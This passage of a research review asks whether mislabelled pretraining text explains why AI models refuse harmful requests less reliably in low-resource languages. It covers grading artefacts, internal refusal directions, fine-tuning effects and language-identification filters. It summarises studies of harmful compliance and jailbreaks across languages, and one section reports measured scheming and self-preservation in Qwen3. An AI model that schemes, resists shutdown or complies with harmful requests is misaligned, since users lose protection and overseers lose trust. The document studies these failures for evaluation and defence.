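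Translation can make a harmful request harmless or meaningless, and a model that answers the translated request has done nothing wrong. A grader that compares the answer with the English original may still count it as harmful, which would exaggerate the gap. If the grader looks only at the answer, it will probably count it as safe, which would hide a gap.

The choice of translator can change the result even when the translations are good. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested how well models make decisions such as whether a text is toxic. On safety tasks, the models' accuracy fell by 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil. The paper attributes the difference to the translators, since people had translated the Swahili toxicity texts and a language model had translated the Tamil ones. Machine translations may stay closer to English wording, which would make them easier for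 a model trained mostly on English.

#### Replies in another language

A grader that expects replies in one language can misjudge those in another.

LSR's grader searched mainly for English refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and also counted any reply shorter than 20 words as a refusal. It would therefore count a long refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. If a model refused 90% of requests in both English and Yoruba, but 40% of its refusals to the Yoruba requests were long replies in Yoruba, the grader would report a 54% refusal rate for Yoruba, almost exactly the published figure. Faruna acknowledges this weakness. The study also documents one harmful reply in each of the four languages, so grading errors probably don't explain the whole gap, but the gap's size is very uncertain.

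A simple check is to measure how often models reply in the language of the request. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, both models did so at least 94.6% of the time, so mixed languages can have had little effect on the results.

#### Judges with a poor command of the language

Human raters are expensive, so most large tests use a language model as the judge. If it knows a language badly, it may miss harmful replies or flag safe ones. Let h be the true share of harmful replies, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is:

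measured rate = h × s + (1 − h) × f

Suppose 5% of a model's replies are harmful in both English and Swahili, and the judge catches 90% of them in both. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies in English and 10% in Swahili, the measured rates of harm are 6.4% and 14%, a gap of almost 8 points even though the true rates are equal. As with language identification, false positives matter most when the target is rare, so this error is a particular risk when testing the safest models.

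A judge that misses harmful replies has the opposite effect. If 30% of a model's replies are harmful in both English and Swahili, and a judge with no false alarms catches 95% of the harmful ones in English but 60% in Swahili, the model will look about 10 points safer in Swahili.

Model judges do make such errors. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint government exercise that tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages and compared a model judge with human raters. The judge and the raters differed materially in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Japanese has plenty of web text, so a judge's errors are not limited to low-resource languages. *Lost in Translation, Not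 in Confidence* reports that models' accuracy at recognising toxicity fell by 37 points on texts that people had translated into Swahili.

But some AI judges agree closely with people. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and two human raters assessed 300 replies in ten languages, and GPT-5.2 agreed with the raters on whether a reply was safe in 93% to 97% of cases. The raters used Google Translate to read the replies in most of the languages, so they could have missed some of the same things as GPT-5.2.

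#### Incomprehension counted as safety

If a test counts every reply without harmful content as safe, a model will look safest in the languages it knows too poorly to give a useful answer.

Aya 101, a 2024 model from Cohere that covers 101 languages including Yoruba, is the clearest example. In the study by Anyanwu and colleagues, its rate of harmful replies fell from 60% in English to 25% in Yoruba. This drop may not mean the model was safer in Yoruba, because it showed understanding of only 28% of the Yoruba requests, compared with 68% of the English ones. Some of its Yoruba replies were stock phrases unrelated to the request.

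Dividing the share of harmful replies by the share of understood requests gives about 88% in English (0.60 / 0.68) and 89% in Yoruba (0.25 / 0.28). If all the harmful replies came from requests that the model understood, it was about equally harmful in the two languages when it understood the request. This correction is rough because the raters scored harm and understanding separately. For Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba, they marked more replies as harmful (11%) than as showing understanding (8%).

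The result for Aya 101 makes sense because its developers had not trained it to refuse anything. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the model gave harmful answers to 89% to 90% of adversarial requests, whatever the language. The developers then trained a second version for safety in several languages. With GPT-4 as the judge, this version gave harmful answers to 1% of requests in English and Chinese and to 10% in Hindi and Gaelic. Safety training made the model much safer in every language, but it worked less well in some, which created a gap between languages.

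Ratings of comprehension also have problems. Raters judged that GPT-4o mini understood 50% of the requests in English and 72% in Yoruba, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of the English requests, and the raters may have counted many of its brief refusals as failures to understand. They did not do this consistently, since Gemini refused even more often and still scored 98% for comprehension.

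Another approach is to leave out requests that a model can fulfil in only some languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B in six languages on 100 requests from the standard HarmBench collection. Some were for copyrighted song lyrics. The model could reproduce lyrics in English but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so these requests measured its skill rather than its safety. On 75 requests that the model could attempt in every language, it gave no unsafe replies in English and between five and eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

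*AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, scores safety and language quality separately. A reply that avoids harm only because it is incoherent or off-topic does not count as safe. This seems to be the best rule for low-resource languages, though it requires raters or judges who can tell a refusal from a failure to understand.

Failure to understand probably matters less for stronger models. Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked whether it explained why xAI's Grok models were safer in low-resource languages than in English. Only 2.2% of replies showed a failure to understand, too few to explain the difference.

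### Where the gap holds up

The evidence is strongest for small and open models in African and South Asian languages. GPT-4o mini has a large safety gap between Yoruba and English, which native speakers confirmed, and it understood most of the Yoruba requests. Llama 3.3 70B also has a gap in Yoruba even though it understood less than a third of the requests, so the gap would probably be larger if it understood more of them. Safety was worse in Bengali than in English for eight of nine models in LinguaSafe, for Llama 3.1 8B in the HarmBench test, and in *All Languages Matter*. These tests used different requests and graders, so a single measurement error is unlikely to explain all three results.

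Other results conflict even for the same model. Llama 3.1 8B appeared less safe in Yoruba than in English on HarmBench, but far safer in the study by Anyanwu and colleagues. Its rates of harmful replies in Yoruba were similar, at 7% to 11% on HarmBench and 11% in the study, but its English rates were 0% and 34%. Anyanwu and colleagues included many requests for stereotypes, which models seldom refuse in any language, while a small automatic judge scored the HarmBench replies and may have missed some harmful ones. Whether a model appears more or less safe in another language can therefore depend as much on the English requests as on that language.

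The evidence on Google's Gemini Flash models is also mixed. Native speakers found no safety gap in Yoruba for version 2.0. Version 2.5 had a large gap in LSR, where the requests did not match, and a moderate gap in the four languages of AIR-BENCH Live. The later version may be less consistent across languages, but no study has tested both versions on the same requests.

Some models are less safe in English than in low-resource languages. Of the 61 combinations of model and settings that Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested, 22 failed most often in English, including every one that used Grok. Bengali, one of the least safe languages in other tests, was the safest for Grok.

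Safety tests rarely include the languages with the worst labelling errors. Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed safety datasets using a scale that ranks languages from 0 to 5 by how much data they have. About 90% of the datasets included a language from the highest class, but only 7.7% included one from the lowest. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* and likewise found that most were designed for high-resource settings where English dominates. Much of the best evidence for a safety gap comes from Yoruba and Bengali, which have tens of millions of speakers or more. Readers found that at most 11% of Yoruba documents in HPLT 3.0 were in the wrong language. There are hardly any measurements of refusal to compare with corpus quality for languages such as Dagbani, where nearly all the text was originally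 mislabelled.

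## Does mislabelled text explain the safety gap, or do other causes?

Mislabelled text is only one possible cause of the safety gap, and nobody has measured how much it contributes. Studies of models' internal workings suggest that a more likely cause is the failure of mostly English safety training to carry over to the low-resource languages examined. In these languages, models' internal representations often distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models answer the harmful ones anyway. Poor pretraining text could still make such answers more likely.

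Several causes could operate at once, but they make different predictions:

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Mislabelled text | Among languages with equally large corpora, the gap is wider where fewer documents are in the right language |
| Too little text | The gap narrows as the amount of genuine text grows, however clean the corpus is |
| Safety examples mostly in English | A few safety examples in the language narrow the gap without any new pretraining text |
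| Refusal that fails to transfer | The model registers harm in the language but refuses less often than in English |
| Words split into many tokens | The gap widens with the number of tokens per word, even among languages with equal amounts of text |
| Test artefacts | The gap shrinks with better translations and human graders |

Saying that refusal fails to transfer to a language describes what happens inside a model. Either a lack of safety examples in that language or a poor command of it could cause the failure.

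### Amount of text and number of tokens

The safety gap follows the amount of text available in each language fairly closely. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages, which they grouped by share of Common Crawl. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a share above 1%, 78.9% in those between 0.1% and 1%, and 43.9% in those below 0.1%. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a similar decline across 12 Indian languages.

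We cannot use this pattern to separate the effects of scarce text from those of bad labels, partly because of how researchers measure scarcity. They rarely know what a model was trained on, so they use Common Crawl's language statistics. Caswell and colleagues advise caution with statistics on the web's languages, which probably come from highly imperfect language identifiers. A language's apparent share of the web can therefore reflect both how much text it really has and the identifier's mistakes.

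The effect of token splitting is also hard to isolate. Developers build a model's vocabulary mostly from large languages, so words in small languages often break into more pieces. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) proposes that this weakens refusals because the model links safety concepts only loosely to those pieces. *The Token Tax* (2025) measured accuracy on knowledge tests, not refusals. In the 12 of 50 comparisons with the strongest statistical support, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. But languages with little training text also tend to have more tokens per word, so the lack of text may explain part of the drop.

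Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, recorded the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in 31 languages while it answered as its usual assistant self and while it played other characters. For each language, they called the difference between the two averages the "assistant direction". On a scale where 1 means identical to the English direction, Spanish scored 0.91 and Swahili 0.38. Languages with a larger share of Common Crawl tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.77), and the trend persisted after the researchers controlled for the number of tokens per word.

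Token splitting is therefore unlikely to fully explain these internal differences. Chinese was an exception to the trend. It has one of the largest shares of Common Crawl, but its direction scored only 0.62. Yoo and colleagues suggest that training by the model's Chinese developer may have given it a somewhat different persona in Chinese. They could not tell whether the differences between languages arose in pretraining or later, because the training data is not public.

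### The item-response study

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the causes statistically in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They sent 315 harmful requests in 10 languages to 16 models from five companies. They ran most models at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to each request, or about 1.9 million responses in all.

The researchers analysed them with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here, the models are the pupils and a safe answer counts as correct. The method estimates four main quantities:

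- **θ (theta)** is how safe the model is in general.
- **β (beta)** is how hard it is to answer a particular request safely in English.
- **γ (gamma)** is how much harder safe answers are in a given language, across all requests and models.
- **τ (tau)** is the extra difficulty of one particular request in one particular language.

The formula also includes δ, which adjusts for a model that is unusually safe or unsafe in a language, and α, which reflects how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones:

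chance of a safe answer = σ(α × (θ + δ − β − γ − τ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that θ is 1.3, β is −1, α is 1 and δ is 0. In English, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the chance of a safe answer is σ(2.3), or 91%. If Swahili has a γ of 0.3, the chance falls to 88%. If the request is also especially hard in Swahili, with a τ of 1.5, the chance falls to 62%.

If many developers trained on similarly mislabelled Swahili, every model would be less safe in Swahili, so most of the effect should appear in γ. Differences in safety training between developers should appear in δ. The study found that δ varied in direction, with GPT and Claude models tending to be less safe in other languages than in English, and Grok and DeepSeek models tending to be safer.

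#### Models that are least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English: all 16 from Grok, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Because the same model appears at several settings, 22 overstates the number of independent cases. When the researchers kept only one configuration per model, 6 of 16 gave unsafe answers most often in English.

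English has more web text than any other language, and its corpora are among the cleanest, so neither scarce nor mislabelled text can explain why a model would be least safe in English. The developer's choices in safety training are a more plausible reason.

Which configurations are least safe in English also depends on the requests used to test them. On a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. A developer's safety training does not change between tests, so training alone cannot explain this difference.

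#### Translations and culture

Bad translations explain little of the overall pattern, since translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. But a few requests were severely mistranslated, such as "hot-wire a car" as "warm a car", and these were overrepresented among the most extreme values of τ.

Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also examined 30 requests with perfect translations but extreme values of τ. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution, in 12 of them. High values of τ were more common for physical harms, such as theft and weapons, than for abstract ones such as discrimination.

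Narrow pretraining text could contribute to this. A corpus made up mostly of scripture would teach a model little about stealing cars, even if every label were correct. But the study included no data on the models' training text, so it cannot test this idea.

#### Other signs of test artefacts

Some gaps may be too small to distinguish from chance. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) compared English with four low-resource languages. English had the lowest rate of harmful answers for every model, but the overall effect of language on that rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Language did affect how often the models gave irrelevant answers.

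Test artefacts can also hide a gap. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a base model appeared very safe in Hausa only because it could not write the language fluently. Its refusal rate, the usual measure of safety, was already at its maximum before any safety training.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* included a partial check for translation errors. When only requests that two translation systems rendered similarly were kept, the rate of unsafe answers in each language changed by at most 2.4 percentage points. The paper still could not determine how much of the safety gap it found came from translation errors, grading errors, a lack of pretraining text or cultural differences.

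### What happens inside the model when it fails to refuse

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may not have detected the harm, or it may have detected it and still not refused. The answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers have examined the models' internal activity.

As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers average the activations for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones to get a "harmfulness direction". They can then score any new request by how far its activation points in that direction.

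#### Harm that a model registers but does not act on

Aziz and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other 13. They judged the scores by AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most languages scored above 0.85, including several in which the models refused fewer than half of the harmful requests.

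But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, which could prevent refusals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that harmful English requests score about 10, harmless ones score about 2, and the model refuses anything above 6. If harmful Swahili requests score about 5 and harmless ones about −2, the scores still separate the two kinds clearly, but the model answers both.

The researchers then tested whether the direction influences refusals. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests in high-resource languages. Adding it restored many refusals in low-resource languages, although it had to be added more strongly there.

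They also built a simple classifier that added the direction only when a request seemed harmful, and adjusted it using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in each low-resource language. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, about halfway to the high-resource average, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. The models received no new training, so at least that much of the gap could be closed without better pretraining text.

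The rest of the difference is harder to explain. In Qwen, about two thirds of the remaining failures occurred even though the classifier had flagged the request and added the direction. Most of Gemma's remaining failures were on requests the classifier had missed.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from attacks in 18 languages. The refusal mechanism was intact in low-resource languages, but harmful requests did not trigger it because the activations they produced were too weak along the directions that lead to refusal.

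#### The English refusal signal in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English signal remains in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in English, r(en), and the same difference in another language, r(L). The share of the English signal that remains is:

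share kept = (r(L) · r(en)) / (r(en) · r(en)) × 100%

The dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If the two differences were identical, the share would be 100%. If they were unrelated, it would be about 0%. A negative share means that harmful requests move slightly the opposite way from harmful requests in English. These are the results for literal translations, at one middle layer of each model:

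| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Every share was below 10% except Swahili in Llama. Adapting the requests to the local culture changed the internal difference within each language little, so cultural wording does not seem to be the main obstacle.

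These results are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5 and Llama models. In Qwen2.5, the negative share for Swahili means that harmful requests scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones, whereas Aziz and colleagues found that they scored higher. The two studies used different requests. Aziz and colleagues also drew their direction from ten languages instead of English alone, so it may capture more of what the languages share.

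The study by Aziz and colleagues is stronger evidence for what explains refusals, because they changed the signal and counted the refusals that followed. Oppong and colleagues measured only the geometry of the activations and did not collect answers, but their result shows that a direction calculated from English alone can be a poor indicator of harm in other languages.

#### Sarvam-30B

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) traced the failure in more detail in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major languages of India. They compared English with Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

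In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions were nearly the same in every language, with a similarity of about 0.9 out of 1 between English and the Indian languages. But the change that produces a refusal happens in later layers and points in an almost unrelated direction.

Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. In a middle layer, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language. In the last layer, at most two were. The model therefore detects harm in much the same way in all six languages but refuses through largely different experts. Kompella and Mahajan suggest this could explain why refusal fails in one language but not another.

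They also added the harmfulness direction at every step while the model wrote its answer. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. With a random direction of the same strength, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests.

### Why this points to safety training, and what pretraining could add

A model learns what words mean mostly in pretraining. If mislabelled text had left it with hardly any Swahili, it should be unable to tell harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones. If it can tell them apart but still doesn't refuse the harmful ones, the weak point is more likely the link between harm and refusal that safety training creates.

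Researchers can also strengthen this link without new pretraining text, as Aziz and colleagues did. If mislabelled text mainly prevented the model from understanding requests, we would not expect such an easy improvement.

Pretraining could still contribute by weakening the harm signal. In Sarvam-30B, the harmfulness direction was about 1.5 to 1.7 times as strong in English as in the Indian languages. If safety training teaches the model to refuse when the signal reaches a level typical of English, a weaker signal may not trigger a refusal. More or cleaner text in a language might strengthen the signal, but nobody has tested this.

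A model may also learn less from safety examples in a language it learned poorly in pretraining. Faruna cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which training on human preferences reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones.

The choice of languages also limits the evidence. Swahili, Yoruba and Hindi are far better represented online than languages such as Dagbani, so a model may recognise harm in Swahili but not in a language whose corpus was almost entirely mislabelled. A model may also separate harmful test requests from harmless ones without fully understanding them, simply because the harmful ones contain more words such as "bomb".

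### What harmless fine-tuning does to safety

When an experiment changes a model after pretraining, the pretraining text stays the same, so its language labels cannot explain any resulting change in safety.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless questions and answers. They repeated the experiment with the same material in nine languages, then tested each model on 440 harmful requests in English and in the language it was fine-tuned in. The largest increase they highlight was in Gemma-3-4B, which complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests after fine-tuning in Portuguese as it had before.

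Other results varied widely. The table shows harmful compliance rates for the smallest model of each family, before and after fine-tuning in Portuguese or Hindi:

| Model | Fine-tuning language | Requests in English | Requests in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30% → 72% | 18% → 60% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30% → 77% | 17% → 42% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 35% → 50% | 13% → 26% |
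| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 35% → 51% | 23% → 14% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83% → 73% | 66% → 43% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83% → 37% | 42% → 5% |

Qwen3-0.6B's rates may have fallen because the fine-tuning damaged the model rather than made it safer. The model also complied with fewer harmless requests.

In Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, the relative increase in harmful compliance tended to be larger in high-resource languages. The other four models showed no significant relationship between the increase and a language's resources. This does not fit the simple account that safety is most fragile in the languages with the least text. But the comparison included only nine languages, and Irish, which has the fewest resources of the nine, also had the worst fine-tuning data. Native speakers judged 17% of the Irish translations they checked to be inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other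 language.

The automatic grader may also have exaggerated some of the increases. Hawkins and colleagues translated answers back into English before grading them. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) checked a different automatic grader against human judgements. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. The grader flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards, with no clear change in English.

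Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. All three found a rise, but it was only about 40% to 75% as large as the one the grader found. If the same correction applied to the fourfold increase in Portuguese, the true increase would be 2.2-fold to 3.3-fold. This is only an illustration, because the Portuguese result involved a different language, model and grader.

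The flagged rate in Korean rose even without Korean training examples. It still reached about 18% when Nikkumbh and colleagues replaced those examples with more English and Chinese ones. The flagged rate barely rose in Swahili, which has much less web text than Korean, though the grader was also less accurate in Swahili. Adding copies of 47 refusals from the original model to the training data reduced the Korean rise.

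Together, the two studies show that later training can change safety much more in one language than in another, even when pretraining is identical. They do not show that the gaps in widely used models arose this way.

### Pretraining coverage and scheming

*LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) links pretraining directly to a different safety problem, scheming, in which a model secretly pursues other goals while appearing to cooperate. The study tested Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B in six languages. One AI model acted out scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, and another scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on five traits.

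| Language | Average score | Average without self-preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.06 | 2.32 |
| English | 2.08 | 2.35 |
| Spanish | 2.63 | 2.44 |
| Arabic | 2.64 | 3.05 |
| Portuguese | 2.65 | 2.66 |
| Vietnamese | 3.16 | 2.86 |

The average for the last four languages was 34.2% higher than for Chinese and English. This is a correlation, and the study had few controls. The researchers did not know how much text in each language the model was trained on. They inferred from reports on related models that Chinese and English made up most of it, and treated the other four languages as one group. Spanish, one of those four, is a high-resource language by most measures, so the study provides little evidence about languages with scarce text.

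Much of the difference comes from one trait, self-preservation, which scored 1.0 in Chinese, English and Arabic but 4.4 in Vietnamese. Without it, the difference between the groups falls from 34% to 18% (last column).

The statistical test also overstates the strength of the evidence. Truong and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.019 from shuffling the 30 scores for five traits in six languages, which treats the five scores from each language as independent. There are only 15 ways to choose two of the six languages, so a test that shuffled whole languages could not give a one-sided p-value below 1/15, or 0.067.

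The study also did not control for translation. Language instructors checked only ten samples, all in Chinese or Spanish, and a single model judged all the conversations. Even if the correlation is real, it would not show that pretraining was the cause, because Chinese and English probably also received the most safety training. The study did not examine the accuracy of language labels.

### Tests that would isolate mislabelling

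The obvious test is to compare languages whose corpora are equally large but differ in labelling precision. If mislabelling matters, the safety gap should be larger where precision is lower.

In the unfiltered crawl by Caswell and colleagues, 98.8% of the sentences labelled Divehi were in Divehi, but only 4.0% of those labelled Bhojpuri were in Bhojpuri. Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi, which uses the same script and has far more text online. A model trained on equal amounts of text labelled Divehi and Bhojpuri should therefore have a smaller safety gap in Divehi.

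Causes other than mislabelling would probably make the safety gap smaller in Bhojpuri than in Divehi. Bhojpuri's similarity to Hindi should help a model understand it, and may help refusals carry over from Hindi. Divehi's unusual script probably makes its words split into more tokens. A smaller gap in Divehi would therefore be fairly strong evidence that mislabelling matters. A smaller gap in Bhojpuri would be much weaker evidence against it, because the other causes could hide the effect of mislabelling.

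Twi and Oromo might make a fairer pair. Both are African languages written in Latin letters, and neither has a close relative that dominates the web. Precision in the same crawl was 49% for Twi and 5% for Oromo. But developers filter their data differently, so researchers would need to measure precision again in the corpus a model was trained on.

#### Holding the right amount constant

Comparing languages with equally large corpora does not separate the effects of mislabelling from those of a shortage of text. Suppose two languages each have 100,000 labelled documents, and the labels are correct for 90% of them in the first language and 10% in the second. The second language then has only 10,000 genuine documents, compared with 90,000 in the first. A larger safety gap in the second language could come from the mislabelled documents, the lack of genuine ones, or both.

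A survey of many languages could estimate these effects separately:

gap = a + b × log(genuine documents) + c × (share of wrong documents) + d × (tokens per word)

A value of c clearly above zero would mean that languages with dirtier corpora have larger safety gaps than expected from their amount of genuine text and their tokens per word. The survey would also need to account for safety examples in each language and for closely related large languages. It would require models with public training data, which are scarce. Truong and colleagues call this scarcity the main limitation of their study.

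Measuring a model's internal representations could help explain the result. If mislabelling weakens safety by leaving the model with a poor command of a language, its representations of harmful and harmless requests should be harder to tell apart in languages with low identification precision. If they are equally easy to tell apart across languages but refusal rates still differ, the cause probably lies in safety training.

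#### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have varied language labels and then measured refusals. A direct experiment could use a language with plenty of reliable text, such as Hindi, and make part of it artificially scarce. The researchers would then know exactly which documents were genuine. They could train otherwise identical models on three versions of the Hindi corpus:

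| Version | Genuine Hindi documents | Wrong-language documents labelled Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Large and clean | 100,000 | 0 |
| Contaminated | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Small and clean | 10,000 | 0 |

All the models would train on the same text in other languages, with extra English to equalise the total amount of text, and then receive the same English safety training. Native speakers would grade the models' answers to matching harmful and harmless requests in Hindi and English, and record whether each model had understood the request.

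Comparing the large clean version with the small clean one would show the effect of less Hindi. Comparing the contaminated version with the small clean one would show whether the wrong documents do any harm of their own. Another pair of models could use the unedited output of a real identifier and a corrected version of it, because real identifiers also discard genuine pages.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful compliance from 10% to 15%, researchers would need to test each model on about 700 requests. They would also need to train each version several times. When Nikkumbh and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning three times, changing only the random starting point, the flagged rate in Korean ranged from 15.5% to 19.2%.

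If the model trained on contaminated text refused harmful requests as reliably as the one trained on the small clean corpus, wrong labels would matter mainly when they cause a pipeline to lose genuine text. Removing mislabelled documents would then do little for safety by itself, and developers would gain more by recovering the genuine pages their identifiers had rejected.

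## Which methods correct the language labels, and what do they cost?

A developer can correct language labels by filtering an identifier's output or by building a better identifier. Either approach can turn a nearly useless corpus into one that is mostly in the intended language. But both also discard text in that language, sometimes most of it, and the best method varies by language.

### Wordlist filters

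Most identifiers rely on short runs of letters, so a check on whole words can catch errors they miss. Caswell and colleagues tried two wordlist filters on their crawl.

The known-word rule keeps a sentence only if enough of its words are on a list for the labelled language. The lists were made by sorting words by frequency and having people check the results, and the median list had about 15,000 words. In the main test, at least 20% of a sentence's words had to be on the list. English sentences about essays can be mislabelled as Oromo because the letters "essa" are common in Oromo, but the rule removes them because they contain hardly any Oromo words.

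A developer can raise the percentage for a cleaner corpus or lower it to keep more text. But the rule does little when the mislabelled text is in a closely related language. Nigerian Pidgin shares so many words with English that most English sentences pass as Pidgin. The rule is also weak for languages written without spaces between words. Their lists contain single characters, so almost any sensible text in the same script passes.

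The distinctive-word rule separates a language from its larger relatives. It keeps a sentence if at least one word is common in the labelled language and rare in those relatives. One such word is "wetin", Nigerian Pidgin for "what". The sentence "no dey buy wetin we no need" ("don't go buying what we don't need") passes, while an English product description labelled as Pidgin fails. The rule also discards Pidgin sentences without a distinctive word, including formal ones that look identical to English.

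To choose the words, Caswell and colleagues gave each one a score called TF-IDF-IIF, which multiplies three numbers:

- **TF (term frequency)** is how often the word appears in the language's own training text.
- **IDF (inverse document frequency)** is smaller for words that appear in the training text of many other languages.
- **IIF (inverse internet frequency)** is 1 divided by the word's frequency on the web, which the researchers estimated from 7 million random sentences.

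IDF gives a word shared with English the same weight as a word shared with K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala, even though English is a far larger source of mislabelled text. IIF gives English words less weight because they are so common online.

The published formula gives IDF as log(1/n), where n is the number of other languages with the word. That is zero or negative, so the intended formula is probably the standard one, log(total number of languages / n). The invented example below uses the standard formula with 500 languages.

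| Word | Share of words in Pidgin text | Other languages with the word | Share of words on the web | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wetin | 0.5% | 4 | 0.00001% | 241,000 |
| help | 0.1% | 100 | 0.05% | 3.2 |
| the | 1% | 400 | 2% | 0.11 |

The score for "wetin" is 0.005 × log(500/4) / 0.0000001. The filter then adds words, starting with the highest-scoring, until a chosen share of genuine test sentences contain at least one of them. The best share varied by language, from 75% to 100%, because a small change in recall sometimes made a large difference to precision.

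### A neural identifier trained on the noisy crawl

Caswell and colleagues also used their crawl to train a better identifier, even though many of the crawl's labels were wrong. They used semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled data. They trained a Transformer to label clean sentences by language and, at the same time, to reconstruct text from the crawl. Reconstruction requires no correct labels but exposes the identifier to the messy writing of the web.

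On clean test sentences in 212 languages, a Transformer that learned only the labelling task had a false positive rate 21% lower than the n-gram identifier's. With the crawled text added, the rate was 37% lower.

### How the filters performed on the crawl

Clean sentences are an easy test, so the researchers also asked speakers of each language, or of a closely related one, to judge samples from the crawl before and after each filter.

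| Method | Median precision | Median share of the crawl removed | Median recall on clean test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Known-word rule | 52.5% | 60.1% | 98.5% |
| Distinctive-word rule | 47.5% | 64.9% | 92.0% |
| Neural identifier | 71.2% | 82.6% | 98.7% |

These medians do not quite match those calculated from the published results for individual languages. Across the 17 languages listed, median precision is 6% without a filter, 59% with the known-word rule, 49% with the distinctive-word rule and 60% with the neural identifier. The neural identifier may therefore have almost no overall advantage over the simple known-word rule.

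The differences between languages are much larger:

| Label | No filter | Known-word rule | Distinctive-word rule | Neural identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 5% | 78% | 80% | 33% |
| Cherokee | 16% | 95% | 97% | 47% |
| Bhojpuri | 4% | 3% | 4% | 83% |
| Zhuang | 1% | 59% | 3% | 15% |
| Guinea-Bissau Creole | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wordlists worked well for Oromo and Cherokee, where most of the mislabelled text was English, which shares few words with either language. The neural identifier could not filter out English written in decorative Cherokee letters. For Bhojpuri, the wordlists failed because the language shares so much vocabulary with Hindi, but the neural identifier raised precision to 83%. No method worked for Guinea-Bissau Creole, which resembles both Portuguese and Papiamentu, a Caribbean creole that the identifier did not cover.

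#### How much genuine text the filters removed

The recall figures above come from clean sentences, and recall on the web can be much lower. The published results allow a rough estimate:

share of genuine text kept = share of the crawl kept × precision after / precision before

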